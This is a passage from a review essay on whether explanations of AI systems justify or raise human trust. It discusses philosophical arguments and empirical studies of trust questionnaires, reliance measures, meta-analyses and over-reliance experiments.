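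Shen offers a general argument that explanation is unnecessary. He treats an AI system as a tool, so that trusting it depends only on how it behaves. A person who wants to know whether it will fulfil a contract has to estimate

P(the system fulfils the contract | B)

where B is all the evidence she has about its behaviour. Shen calls a piece of this evidence, together with the conclusion it supports, a behaviour certificate. Some certificates come from explanations. If an explanation shows that a classifier recognises chocolate sauce by looking for spoons, for example, it will probably mislabel pictures of spoons without sauce. Others come from running the system on new cases.

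He then ranks how much access a person can have to a model:

| Level | What the person can do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, since she does not know that the model exists |
| 1 | Run the model to a limited extent |
| 2 | Run it at will, on any data, without seeing inside |
| 3 | Run it at will and understand how it works |

Shen concludes that level 2 is sufficient for evaluating trust and level 3 is unnecessary, because trust is about behaviour and a person at level 2 can observe the model's behaviour on any case she likes. He also argues that level 2 is necessary, at least for complicated systems. Programmers who have read a large program's code still want to see it work before they trust it, and regulators who understand a medicine's mechanism still want to see it work before they approve it.

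The argument is valid if trust concerns only behaviour, but it does little to account for the effort of testing. Suppose a hospital wants to be sure that a model makes a dangerous mistake in fewer than one case in 1,000. A model that fails exactly that often has a 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or 5%, chance of getting through 3,000 random test cases without a failure. To be reasonably confident, the hospital therefore needs about 3,000 cases that resemble its future patients without a single failure, and many more if some failures occur. An explanation might expose the fault in a single case. Shen acknowledges that testing can take enormous effort, and that interpretability can reduce the data needed and help when nobody has specified the contract precisely.

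Shen's argument also leaves room for some kinds of explanation. He considers it unnecessary to see inside the model, but at level 2 a bank can produce a counterfactual for a loan applicant without doing so, and a counterfactual counts as an explanation in the usual sense.

Most patients and loan applicants cannot run a model at will, so they have to depend on other people's tests, often through some form of certification. Duenser and Douglas describe procedural trust, which arises when a developer announces that it follows a set of procedures that both sides accept as legitimate. If an inspector has tested a diagnostic tool properly, a patient can have good reason to trust it without an explanation, and without knowing whether the inspector used one, but she has to trust the inspector. Duenser and Douglas note that procedures can also make a developer seem less trustworthy, because people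 may attribute its good conduct to the rules.

The answer may also depend on the kind of trust. In *Trust, Explainability and AI*, Baron (2025) argues that explainability is plausibly necessary for some kinds of trust that are not appropriate for AI, but unnecessary for the kinds that are. He discusses several kinds of trust in *AI, reliability and trust* (2025), an episode of the Australian radio programme Philosopher's Zone.

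Baron begins with reliance. He imagines an alien device that produces recipes to suit its user's taste. Nobody could explain it, even in principle, but it would be reasonable to rely on it once it had produced enough good recipes. He thinks the same record could support an unquestioning attitude, which is Nguyen's form of trust. People sometimes adopt this attitude because constant questioning would stop them from using the thing. A person can also give a system the authority to make decisions for her, as she might give a lawyer power of attorney. She then expects it to work as its makers said it should, and can hold them responsible if it does not.

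Explanation matters more if trust requires goodwill. If someone trusts a friend to look after her cat and to do it out of concern for her, she needs some understanding of why he acts as he does. But Baron, like Ryan, thinks it would be a mistake to trust current AI systems in this way.

The philosopher Ning Fan replied that opacity makes AI systems inappropriate objects of trust. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, sides with Baron, whose case he considers stronger than Fan allows. Baron seems right that explanation isn't always necessary for justified trust, since one opaque device with a good enough record is a counterexample.

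But the alien device is an easy case, because a bad recipe does little harm and is obvious to anyone who eats the result. If a judge keeps a defendant in prison because a model predicts that he will reoffend, nobody finds out whether he would have, so the model has no record of accuracy for the predictions that keep people in prison. Trust in general does not require examining a model's reasoning, but in such cases doing so may be one of the few ways to find a fault.

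Baron also sees a use for explanations that does not depend on trust. A person who receives a debt notice from Centrelink, Australia's welfare agency, needs an explanation that would help her challenge the decision. Telling her that "the AI worked it out" would not be enough, even if the AI were usually right.

### Whether an explanation is enough

Kearns argues that even a perfect explanation is not enough for trust. Suppose a mechanic gets a car running and explains that he hit the hood with a wrench and it started. His explanation is accurate, complete and easy to understand, but it shows that people shouldn't trust him to fix cars.

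The example refutes the claim that accurate explanations always produce trust, but few people who have considered the wolf detector would defend that claim. A more careful claim is that an explanation is enough for trust if it is faithful and reveals good reasoning, which is close to what Jacovi et al. require for intrinsic trust. The mechanic's explanation does not meet this condition because it reveals bad reasoning.

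Even this version requires a listener who can tell good reasoning from bad. Kearns discusses a model that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. A method called integrated gradients compares the photograph with a neutral image, such as an all-black one, and gives each pixel a score for its contribution to the difference in the model's output. The high-scoring pixels tend to cluster around lesions. An eye specialist can judge whether these are the right lesions. Kearns admits that he could not tell a lesion from a speck of dust on the lens, so he would rely more on the fact that specialists usually agreed with the model.

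A specialist who approves of a model's reasoning may still not know how often it leads to the right answer. A judge who reads the rules of Rudin's short model for predicting arrests has a complete explanation of its predictions, but she needs records of what happened to earlier defendants to learn how often the model is wrong.

The rules alone could be enough for a different contract. If the judge wants to be sure that the model does not take a defendant's race as an input, she can read the rules and see that it doesn't, provided the court really uses them. A track record would not show this as directly. If she wants the model to make errors equally often for black and white defendants, she needs data again, because age and past offences are correlated with race. An explanation can therefore be enough to justify trust in how a system works, but rarely in how well it performs.

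### Transparency in place of trust

Karoline Reinhardt's argument that transparency reduces the need for trust fits the definition of trust Jacovi et al. use. If trust requires a perceived risk, an explanation that removed all perceived risk would also remove trust. Kearns gives the example of a cyclist who might not stop at a crossing. A pedestrian who was certain the cyclist would stop would feel no danger and have no need to trust him.

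Some engineers aim to remove the need for trust. Kearns describes "Zero Trust" networks, which give a device very limited access until it has proved its identity, under the motto "never trust, always verify". The inventor of Bitcoin likewise presented it as a way to make payments without relying on trust. An AI system that people could check completely would also remove the need for trust, so its designers would have little reason to measure success by how much people trusted it.

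One reply is that checking takes time. Kearns points out that people drive to work without understanding their carburettor and let dentists treat them without being able to read an X-ray. If they verified everything first, they would have no time for anything else. Even if a hospital gave its doctors a full account of how a diagnostic tool handles every scan, doctors with no time to read the account would still need to trust the tool.

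Verification can also shift trust to something else. Bitcoin users do not have to trust a central bank, but they depend on mathematics and a computer network that most of them cannot check. Similarly, Duenser and Douglas argue that someone who receives an explanation still has to trust the developer to have represented the system accurately, whereas transparency shows her how the system actually operates. This distinction is sound in principle, but a loan applicant who reads a bank's published code still has to trust that the bank is running that code.

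Finally, transparency can reduce the need for trust without reducing trust itself. A doctor who learns how her tool works may be less exposed to its mistakes and also more confident in it. Reinhardt's argument gives a reason to value transparency even if transparency never raises anyone's trust, but it doesn't imply that trust will fall.

### Trust in place of explanation

Most of the literature assumes that trust follows explanation. Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025), in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, argue that people sometimes have to trust because explanation has failed. They support this with a mathematical model that treats explanation as a search for an idea the listener already has.

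In the model, a person's knowledge is a network of concepts, with links between those that fit together. Suppose a biologist wants to explain protein folding to a computer scientist. The biologist's network has N_R concepts, including the one she wants to explain. The computer scientist already has N_K of them, perhaps including "energy minimisation", but the biologist doesn't know which. She tries one concept at a time. When she finds one they share, she can lead the computer scientist from it to protein folding, and the explanation succeeds.

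Truong and colleagues deliberately make the explanation easy. Both people are honest and want it to succeed, they communicate perfectly, and the biologist can put everything she knows into words. Every concept in her network is linked to every other, so she never reaches a dead end. The computer scientist accepts any chain of concepts, however long, that starts from something he knows.

If t − 1 attempts have failed, the chance that the next one succeeds is N_K / (N_R − t), and the expected number of attempts is

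N_R / (N_K + 1)

If the listener shares 50 of the 300 concepts, the biologist needs about six attempts on average. If he shares 10, she needs about 27, and if he shares only one, she needs 150. She should stop when the expected benefit of another attempt isn't worth the time it takes. Since she doesn't know how many concepts they share, each failure gives her a reason to lower her estimate.

She can rationally give up too soon. Suppose there are ten concepts she could try, and she thinks it equally likely that the listener shares four of them or none. Her first attempt has a ½ × 4/10, or 20%, chance of success. If it fails, she thinks there is a 37.5% chance that they share four concepts, and her next attempt has a 17% chance of success. After two failures, the next attempt has a 12.5% chance of success. If success is worth 100 points to her and each attempt takes 15 points of effort, she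 should stop there. But if they do share four concepts, there is a one in three chance (6/10 × 5/9) that her first two attempts fail and she stops without finding one, even though both people are honest and motivated.

If she had been certain that they shared four concepts, her chance of success would have risen from 40% to 44% and then 50% as she eliminated the wrong ones, and she would have kept going. Truong and colleagues show more generally that confidence about how much knowledge is shared helps sustain an explanation.

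Truong and colleagues apply this to AI systems, whose knowledge is extensive and unlike a person's. When an explanation fails, a user can either reject an output that may be valuable or accept it on trust. They consider trust an inferior substitute for understanding, because a person who accepts a result without understanding it can't adapt it to a new problem or teach it properly to someone else. They don't expect better explanation techniques to remove the difficulty entirely, and recommend that developers build track records for their systems in specific fields, like the one calculators have in arithmetic.

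The model shows that explanation can fail even under favorable conditions. It does not show that the user must trust the output, since she can always reject it or check it in other ways. If she accepts it because of a good track record, she has what Jacovi et al. call extrinsic trust, which can be warranted.

The claim that more knowledgeable systems are harder to understand also depends on the assumption that they share no more knowledge with the user. If a system has 3,000 concepts instead of 300 and shares 100 with the user instead of 10, the expected number of attempts rises only from about 27 to about 30. A system trained on human writing may well share more with its users as it learns more.

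Real explainers also have more information to work with than the explainer in the model, who learns only whether each attempt has failed. A listener can say what she already knows or ask about the step that puzzles her, and an AI system can ask her questions. Many useful explanations also require less understanding than the ones in the model. A loan applicant can learn that a higher income would have changed the decision without understanding the concepts the system uses.

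The assumption that the explainer is honest also matters. The listener in the model can safely accept any chain of concepts that reaches something familiar, because the explainer never makes one up. A person who accepts a long explanation from a language model has no such guarantee. Unless she can check the steps, she has to trust the system, or someone who has tested it, before she can learn anything from the explanation.

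## How trust is measured, and whether explanations raise it

Philosophers can work out when an explanation would justify trust, but only experiments and surveys can show whether people who receive explanations trust a system more. In *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI*, Benk, Kerstan and colleagues (2023) collected 1,156 studies that measured people's trust in AI. They also describe an earlier review by Vereschak and colleagues of 83 articles, many of which borrowed a definition of trust from the social sciences without building it properly into the experiment. For example, a researcher might define trust as an attitude but then count how often people follow a system's advice. Results are hard to compare when studies measure trust in different ways.

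### Questionnaires

Nobody can observe an attitude directly, so researchers who regard trust as an attitude usually ask people about it. Participants rate how much they agree with statements, and the researcher adds up or averages the ratings. Scharowski and colleagues recommend established scales such as the 12 statements about automated systems that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000.

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, used ten statements, based on a 2002 scale for consumers' trust in websites. Participants rated them after working with an AI system that checks facts. In shortened form, they were:

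| Subject | Statements |
|---|---|
| Competence | The system is competent at checking claims. It is a capable provider of information. |
| Honesty | The system is honest. It is *not* truthful. |
| Good intentions | Its developers made it to act in users' best interest. They meant to help. |
| Readiness to depend on it | I would *not* feel comfortable depending on it for an important claim. I can always rely on it to find information. I would feel comfortable acting on what it tells me. I would not hesitate to use its information. |

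Each answer scores from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 5 for "strongly agree". The researchers reverse the scores for the two negative statements, so that a 5 becomes a 1, then add up all ten. Totals run from 10 to 50, and someone who answered "neither" throughout would get 30.

The total score combines beliefs that philosophers distinguish. A person who thinks the system is highly competent but suspects its developers' motives can get the same score as one who thinks it is well meant but useless. Baier would say the first person has little trust in the system, and a hospital would not want people to trust its diagnostic tools the way the second person does. Explaining how a system works might well change people's ratings of its competence, but it is less clear why an explanation should change their opinion of the developers' intentions. If it changes their ratings of only two or three of the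 ten statements, the total may hardly change.

### Behaviour

Other researchers measure how people use a system rather than what they say about it. The simplest measure is the share of cases in which a person's decision matches the system's output. This can be misleading, because it includes cases in which the person reached the same conclusion independently.

Weight of advice, a measure from research on how people take advice, avoids this problem by asking for an estimate before and after the person sees the output:

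weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a woman values a house at £300,000, the system values it at £400,000, and she revises her estimate to £375,000. Her weight of advice is 75,000/100,000, or 0.75. It would be 0 if she had ignored the system and 1 if she had adopted its figure. The measure is undefined when her first estimate equals the advice, because the difference between them, which is the denominator, is zero.

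Researchers can also measure trust by letting people choose whether they or the system should do the task. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, call trust measured this way "demonstrated trust". They preferred it to a questionnaire because critics consider self-reported trust unreliable and open to bias.

Behaviour is also an imperfect measure of trust, because it depends on other things too. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* describes a 1994 study by Lee and Moray, in which operators did not use automation when they trusted it less than they trusted themselves. An explanation that showed someone how difficult a task was could therefore increase her reliance on a system by lowering her confidence in herself, without changing her opinion of the system. Trust can also vary while reliance stays the same. Scharowski and colleagues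 cite an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues, whose participants rated some automated aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them.

Scharowski and colleagues compare two experiments from 2019 to show what can go wrong when researchers use "trust" for both kinds of measure. Lai and Tan asked people to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Explanations that highlighted important words or showed similar reviews improved people's decisions. Lai and Tan reported that these explanations also increased trust, which they defined as the percentage of cases in which people relied on the machine's prediction. Cheng and colleagues gave people different interfaces for understanding a university admissions algorithm. Those who could see its inner workings understood it better but scored no higher on a trust questionnaire.

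The summaries of the two studies appear to disagree about whether explanations raise trust, but both results can be true because Lai and Tan measured reliance, while Cheng and colleagues measured an attitude. Scharowski and colleagues suggest that treating reliance and attitudes as the same thing may be one reason the evidence looks inconsistent. This comparison can't prove it, because the tasks and explanations also differed, and either team might have got the same result with the other's measure. To find out, researchers would have to measure both in the same experiment, as Scharowski and colleagues recommend.

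### One score with two names

Warren and colleagues did measure both. They recruited 208 people online to judge eight claims with the help of a language model, which labelled each claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage. One claim was that a windmill could spin until it fell apart without generating as much energy as went into building it. The model labelled this false, with 31% certainty. Participants chose whether to use the model's verdict or do more research. They could open the two documents the model had drawn on, and afterwards they ticked the sources behind their decision, such as the explanation, the documents or their own knowledge.

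A third of the participants saw an explanation of the verdict, another third saw an explanation of why the model was more or less certain, and the rest saw only the verdict and the percentage. In the January 2026 version of the paper, Warren and colleagues call the total on the ten statements "subjective trust". People with higher totals said they had used the explanations somewhat more (r = .26) and the documents somewhat less (r = −.29), where r is a correlation coefficient that runs from −1 to 1 and 0 means no linear relationship. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

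A later version of the study is a chapter in Sun's thesis, which went online in November. The statistics are the same, but the score is now called "subjective reliance" because the researchers had come to think the scale essentially measured that. The new name fits the four statements about depending on the system but not the four about honesty and good intentions. It is also easily confused with reliance as behaviour, which the same experiment measured separately. Someone collecting findings on trust would probably include the January version and might well leave out the November one, although both versions report the same participants and answers.

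Under either name, the correlations cannot show whether the explanations led people to trust the system or whether people who already trusted it were content to read the explanation without opening the documents. The comparison between groups favours the second possibility. Researchers assigned the explanations at random, and average scores were 33.4 with explanations of certainty, 33.9 with explanations of the verdict and 32.0 with neither, differences that could be due to chance. The groups also did not differ reliably in how often they used the model's verdict (52%, 58% and 54% of the time).

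The reported correlations between the score and actual reliance are inconsistent. Warren and colleagues report that people with higher scores used the verdict more often across all participants (r = .425), but less often within each of the three groups (r = −.17 to −.35). The groups had almost the same average score and used the verdict about equally often, so combining them could not turn three negative correlations into a clearly positive one. At least one set of figures must be wrong, and both sets appear in both versions of the study.

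Fewer participants opened all the documents when they were given an explanation (55% and 57% in the two groups, compared with 83% without one). Ferrario and Loi define trust partly as reduced monitoring, so they might count this as a sign of trust, even though the questionnaire showed no effect. But the explanations quoted or summarised the documents, so people may have felt less need to open them, whatever they thought of the model.

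### Whether distrust needs its own measure

Warren and colleagues reversed the scores for negative statements because they treated distrust as the opposite of trust. But in 1998, Lewicki, McAllister and Bies argued that trust and distrust are separate dimensions, so low trust is not the same as high distrust. Someone with little trust in a system lacks hope or confidence that it will do her good, while someone who distrusts it expects harm and is wary and watchful. A person could have a lot of both, and use the system where it seems useful while watching closely for trouble.

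In *The Importance of Distrust in AI*, Peters and Visser (2023) argue that making people more willing to rely on a system can correct under-reliance, but that making them less willing is a poor way to correct over-reliance, or following a system when it is wrong. Suppose a diagnostic tool is right about 80 patients out of 100 and a doctor follows it every time. If she becomes less willing to rely on it and follows it for only a random half of her patients, she will avoid about ten of its mistakes but also reject about 40 of its right answers. She would do better to find reasons for rejecting particular outputs. Peters and Visser believe that a "healthy amount" of distrust, alongside trust, would help her do that.

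A single total can hide the difference between neutral answers and strong but conflicting ones. A person who answers "neither" to all ten of Warren and colleagues' statements scores 30. So does one who strongly endorses the system on five of them and strongly rejects it on the other five. An explanation that made people both more hopeful and more watchful could leave their average score unchanged, and the researchers would report that it had no effect.

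The evidence that trust and distrust are separate dimensions is weaker than the argument for it. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* cites several researchers who support the distinction, but also reports the psychologist Vaske's complaint that work on it mostly repeats common-sense assumptions instead of testing them. The doctor's problem doesn't settle the matter either. She needs to judge individual outputs well, but she could do so out of professional habit without distrusting the tool. Her mixed feelings could also come from trusting the tool with common tumours and distrusting it with rare ones, which Jacovi et al. would describe as two attitudes to two contracts. Researchers could check this by asking about each kind of tumour separately. They could also include a few questions about wariness, which would take little extra effort even if trust and distrust turned out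 to be opposites.

### The mixed record

Kästner, Langer and colleagues (2021), in *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability*, formulated the explainability-trust hypothesis as "Explainability is a suitable means for facilitating trust in a stakeholder." They collected statements of it from many papers, including the survey by Gilpin and colleagues. Some of the authors they quote wrote, more cautiously, that explanations could help people reach an appropriate level of trust.

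Kästner and colleagues then compared the hypothesis with experimental results and found some in its favour and many against. Kizilcec found that too much information eroded trust. In a study by Papenmeier and colleagues, an explanation either had no effect on trust or reduced it. Schlicker and colleagues found that explaining automated scheduling decisions did not make healthcare workers consider them more just. Kästner and colleagues count this as evidence against the hypothesis because people who think a decision just usually trust the system more. This is weaker evidence than the other two findings, since a worker may think a schedule unfair and still expect the software to work.

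Kästner and colleagues conclude that some explanations may raise trust in some conditions, but that researchers should not assume it in general. They suggest three reasons why an explanation might fail to do so:

- The person already trusts the system as much as she can.
- The explanation reveals a problem with the system.
- The person can't understand the explanation or can't use it to evaluate the system.

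An explanation may fail to raise trust for different reasons, which call for different responses. The developer should rewrite an explanation that users can't understand, but repair the system if the explanation has revealed a problem with it. If users already trust the system completely, there may be nothing to do, or they may trust it too much. The developer can't tell which of these is the case from a questionnaire that shows no change in trust. Kästner and colleagues thought a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies statistically, would be a good place to start finding out.

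### The average of 90 studies

Four years later, Atf and Lewis (2025) published the meta-analysis *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* They searched three databases for publications from 2017 to 2024 that mentioned both trust and explainability, and found 1,305. They excluded those that did not report the necessary statistics or had used the wrong methods, which left 90.

Atf and Lewis found an average correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.174 to 0.218. They used a random-effects model, which assumes that the true correlation varies from study to study. Their paper elsewhere gives the figure as 0.194, and a model that assumes one true correlation for all the studies gives 0.204, but these differences are too small to matter.

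A correlation of 0.196 is weak. Squaring it gives 0.038, so differences in explainability are associated with only about 4% of the variation in trust. If both quantities follow a bell curve, someone whose system is more explainable than average has about a 56% chance of trusting it more than average, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. Atf and Lewis call the correlation "moderate" in their summary but "weak" in their results. "Weak" is correct on the scale they use, where moderate correlations start at 0.3.

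The correlation also varies a lot between studies. Atf and Lewis report an I² of 78.3%, so about 78% of the variation in the studies' results reflects real differences rather than chance. They estimate that the true correlations have a variance (τ²) of 0.009, which is a standard deviation of about 0.095. If the true correlations follow a bell curve around the average, about 95% of them are between 0.01 and 0.38. That range runs from practically no connection between explainability and trust to a noticeable one, so a developer can't tell from the average which to expect.

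That range includes almost no negative correlations, although Kästner and colleagues had cited experiments in which explanations lowered trust. The selection of studies might partly explain this, since Atf and Lewis excluded more than nine in ten of the publications. They plotted each result against its precision to check whether researchers had left unwelcome results unpublished, and found few signs of this, but the plot covers only the 90 studies they kept.

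It is also unclear how much of the correlation exists because explanations increase trust. If a survey asks people how well a system explains itself and how much they trust it, those who like the system may rate it highly on both. Experiments in which the researcher decides who gets an explanation avoid this problem, but Atf and Lewis combine both kinds of study into a single figure. That figure also combines different measures of trust, since 60 of the studies used questionnaires and the other 30 used methods such as interviews and observation.

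Explanations are one of many influences on trust. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna where Cech and Wagner worked with residents on a tool that showed people their carbon footprints. The residents appreciated the detailed explanation of how the tool calculated its figures, but it made little difference to their experience or their intention to use the tool. They trusted the tool largely because they knew it was made by researchers rather than a company seeking profit.

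### Written explanations of charts

Two experiments published in 2026 avoid the problem of telling cause from effect, because the researchers controlled who saw which explanation. One measured only people's attitudes and the other only their behaviour.

*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) addresses the complaint that many explanations are too technical for the people who receive them. Data scientists often explain a model with a chart. A "beeswarm" plot, for example, uses the position and colour of hundreds of dots to show how each feature affected the model's predictions. Truss and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, explain such charts in ordinary prose.

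In the study, 128 people recruited online saw seven charts from different situations, such as assessing credit risk or inspecting circuit boards. They saw the full set twice, once with the written explanation and once without, in random order. After each chart, they rated on a five-point scale whether they understood how the model worked and whether they trusted its prediction.

Average trust rose from 3.76 without the text to 4.01 with it, and average understanding rose from 3.61 to 3.96. Both increases were statistically significant (p < 0.001). The increase in trust is about what would result if one rating in four went up by one point and the rest stayed the same. Trust rose in all seven situations, significantly in six. In an earlier test with 63 other people and an older language model, trust rose by 0.30.

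The pattern fits two of the reasons Kästner and colleagues gave for explanations failing. People reported understanding the beeswarm plot and a coloured map of a circuit board least, and the text helped most with these charts. Trust rose significantly in every situation except the one with a model that predicts people's jobs from their biographies. Participants trusted that model most overall, so their trust had less room to rise. However, the differences between situations were small enough to be due to chance.

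Truss and colleagues also found that trust tended to rise among participants whose reported understanding rose. The rise in reported understanding statistically accounted for 0.24 of the 0.26-point rise in trust. Early papers on explanation had proposed that explanations raise trust in this way, by improving understanding. But participants only rated whether they understood the models, and nobody tested whether they could say anything true about them. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that a logical-sounding text may have given participants only an "illusion" of understanding.

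Trust may also have risen for another reason. Truss and colleagues had instructed the language model to end each text by describing how the chart helps real users, and to mention improvements in accuracy if the original studies reported any. Participants read in the circuit board text that such maps had raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82% to 93%. This test result is a good reason to think well of the system, but it does not explain how the system reached its output. The circuit board was also among the situations in which trust rose most. A text that only explained the map might have raised trust less.

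The experiment also compared a chart with text to a chart without it. Since the chart is itself an explanation, this tested the effect of adding a second explanation that makes the first easier to read. We can't tell from the results how much people would have trusted the models without any explanation.

### Ranges instead of single values

Röber and colleagues did include a group without explanations. They asked 236 people, also recruited online, to estimate house prices in the Netherlands with help from an AI model. One group saw only the model's estimate, and another also saw how much each feature of the house had contributed to it. The other two groups saw counterfactuals, which described how the house would have to differ for the model to value it at 50,000 less.

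A point counterfactual gives one value for each feature, while an interval counterfactual gives a range. For example, a point counterfactual might be that the estimate would have been 50,000 lower if the living area had been 104 square metres. The interval version might be that the estimate would have been that much lower for any area from 98 to 110 square metres. The range shows more of how the model behaves, and the reader doesn't have to wonder what is special about 104.

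Participants went through 40 houses in two rounds, learning the true price after each house. For each of 30 more houses, they then chose whether they or the AI should estimate the price. The researchers hid three of the ten features for half of these 30 houses. Every error reduced the participants' chance of winning a £50 gift card.

When all the features were visible, people who had seen interval counterfactuals chose the AI significantly more often than people who had seen no explanations (p < 0.01), but people who had seen point counterfactuals or feature contributions did not. When some features were hidden, none of the explanations made a significant difference, and all groups chose the AI more than half the time. Perhaps people who know they lack information prefer to leave the estimate to the AI, whatever they have learned about it.

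Röber and colleagues found no significant differences between the types of explanation, so their results don't quite support their conclusion that interval explanations are superior to the others. Interval counterfactuals differed significantly from no explanation and point counterfactuals did not, but it doesn't follow that the two differ from each other. In the first round, for example, when people estimated prices with the AI's figure in front of them, interval counterfactuals reduced errors by 0.164 on a standardised scale (p < 0.05) and point counterfactuals by 0.123 (p = 0.079). These effects are similar in size, but only the first is significant at the usual 0.05 threshold.

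It is also unclear why the interval group relied on the AI more. If they had understood it better, they should have predicted its estimates more accurately, but in the second round they did not do so significantly better than the other participants. They may have trusted it more or come to doubt their own ability to value houses, but Röber and colleagues did not ask about either.

### When trust ought to fall

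Trust rose in the experiments on charts and house prices, as the researchers had hoped. But a rise in trust is good only if people had trusted the system too little. An explanation that raised people's trust in the wolf detector, for example, would have misled them.

Average trust scores can make a less useful explanation look better. Suppose researchers test two explanations on a good model and a bad one, and people initially rate their trust in each model at 3 out of 5. A faithful list of features raises trust in the good model to 4 and lowers trust in the bad one to 2, so the average doesn't change. A friendly paragraph that fits any model raises both to 3.5. If the study reported only the average, the paragraph would seem more effective, even though only the list helped people tell the models apart.

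Neither Truss and colleagues nor Röber and colleagues deliberately varied the quality of the models, so they could not have detected this. In Röber and colleagues' experiment, people generally made larger errors when they estimated the price themselves than when they let the AI do it, which suggests that relying on it more helped them. But Röber and colleagues accept that they would need to vary the model's accuracy to find out whether the trust was warranted. Atf and Lewis's average has the same problem. If an explanation exposed a poor model and trust fell, the study would lower the average correlation even though the explanation had been useful. Atf and Lewis quote a 2022 paper by Rudin and colleagues, which says that interpretable models "simply allow users to discern whether to trust them."

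Whether a fall in trust counts as a failure depends on what someone wanted from the explanation. Kästner and colleagues distinguish a developer who wants more people to use a product, whether or not it is any good, from a society that wants people to have appropriate trust in reliable technology. An explanation that exposes a fault is a setback for the developer but useful to everyone else, especially if the fault is serious.

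Kästner and colleagues advise engineers to aim for trustworthiness instead of trust, partly because they have more control over it. In their definition, a system is trustworthy to a person if it works properly in its context and the person would be justified in believing that it does. A new cancer detector could be trustworthy to the engineer who built it but not to an oncologist who knows nothing about it. A good explanation could make it trustworthy to the oncologist too, even if her answers on a trust questionnaire stayed the same. Her patients would still need her to follow the detector when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong.

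## Whether explanations help people tell right outputs from wrong ones

Researchers call trust "appropriate" when it leads people to accept a system's right outputs and reject its wrong ones. To find out whether explanations produce appropriate trust, they have to look separately at how people respond to right outputs and to wrong ones.

### What appropriate trust requires

In their 2004 paper, Lee and See described three ways trust can match a system. Calibration is the match between how much a person trusts the system and what the system can do. Resolution is how finely the person's trust tracks differences in capability. A doctor's trust in a tool has poor resolution if it hardly falls when the tool becomes much less accurate. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to particular parts of the system or particular moments. A doctor with specific trust might trust a tool on common tumours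 but not rare ones, or stop trusting it on the day the hospital replaces its scanner.

Good calibration alone won't help a doctor catch an AI tool's mistakes. Suppose a tool that identifies tumours from scans is right about 98% of common tumours and 50% of rare ones, and five scans in six show a common tumour. Overall, it is right 90% of the time. A doctor who expects it to be right 90% of the time on every scan is perfectly calibrated, but she has no reason to look harder at the rare tumours. A table of accuracy by tumour type would give her that reason, but she couldn't use it to work out which of two rare tumours the tool had misjudged. An explanation of a single output might help her do that.

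### Counting both kinds of mistake

Most experiments on this question measure reliance, the behaviour that ought to follow from appropriate trust. They count two kinds of mistake:

over-reliance = wrong outputs followed / all wrong outputs

under-reliance = right outputs rejected / all right outputs

An invented example shows why researchers need both. A system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. A user sees its outputs with no explanation, with explanation A or with explanation B:

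| | No explanation | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right outputs followed (of 80) | 70 | 76 | 76 |
| Wrong outputs followed (of 20) | 12 | 17 | 6 |
| **All outputs followed** | **82** | **93** | **82** |
| **Correct decisions** | **78** | **79** | **90** |
| Under-reliance | 12.5% | 5% | 5% |
| Over-reliance | 60% | 85% | 30% |

Her correct decisions are the right outputs she follows plus the wrong ones she rejects, so without an explanation she makes 70 + 8, or 78. With explanation A, she relies on the system more and makes one more correct decision, and a researcher could report both as successes. But she is worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones. Without an explanation, she follows 87.5% of the right outputs and 60% of the wrong ones, a gap of 27.5 percentage points. With explanation A, the gap is 10 points. She still makes one more correct decision because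 she follows the system more often and most outputs are right. With explanation B, the gap is 65 points, and she makes 12 more correct decisions than without an explanation, although she follows the system equally often. Total reliance therefore doesn't show whether an explanation helped.

The number of correct decisions can also be misleading. If following a wrong output does five times as much harm as rejecting a right one, her mistakes cause 70 units of harm (5 × 12 + 10) without an explanation and 89 units (5 × 17 + 4) with explanation A. She could also have made 80 correct decisions by following every output, more than she makes in either case. Her judgment improves on the system's only with explanation B.

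These rates leave out what the person would have decided alone. Raees and Papangelis sorted the measures used in 22 experiments according to how they deal with this. Ten experiments took what the review calls the traditional view, which compares only the output and the final decision. Another ten took the appropriateness view, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023. It requires people to answer before they see the output, and it uses two rates:

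relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected / cases with a wrong first answer and a right output

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept / cases with a right first answer and a wrong output

The remaining two used the dominance view, from work by Cabitza and colleagues. This view classifies every combination of a person's first answer, the system's output and the person's final decision by whether the system's influence was beneficial or detrimental.

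Suppose the user of explanation B had answered each question before seeing the system's output. Of the 80 questions the system got right, she first got 24 wrong and then corrected 20, so her relative AI reliance is 20/24, or 83%. Of the 20 it got wrong, she first got 16 right and kept 14 of those answers, so her relative self-reliance is 14/16, or 87.5%. Under the traditional view, she over-relied on the system six times, because six of her final decisions match a wrong output. But in four of those cases she had made the same mistake before seeing the output, and only in the other two did she switch from a right answer to a wrong one.

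The appropriateness view gives a more accurate picture of the system's influence, but it changes the task by having people answer before they see the output. Someone who has already given an answer may read the output differently, and a busy doctor may never form her own opinion before reading it. Raees and Papangelis also found more studies that measured over-reliance (13) than under-reliance (eight). If a study measured only over-reliance, an explanation that made people reject every output would get a perfect score.

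### Explanations that left mistakes undetected

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether making a model readable helps people catch its mistakes, in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that multiplied each feature by a fixed amount and added up the results. Some saw this formula, which included $350,000 for each bathroom, and others saw only the predictions. The formula had either two features or eight. The researchers chose the models and apartments so that almost every prediction was the same for everyone, and only the presentation differed.

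People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, but they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. On ordinary apartments, people would have done better, on average, by copying the model's prediction than by adjusting it.

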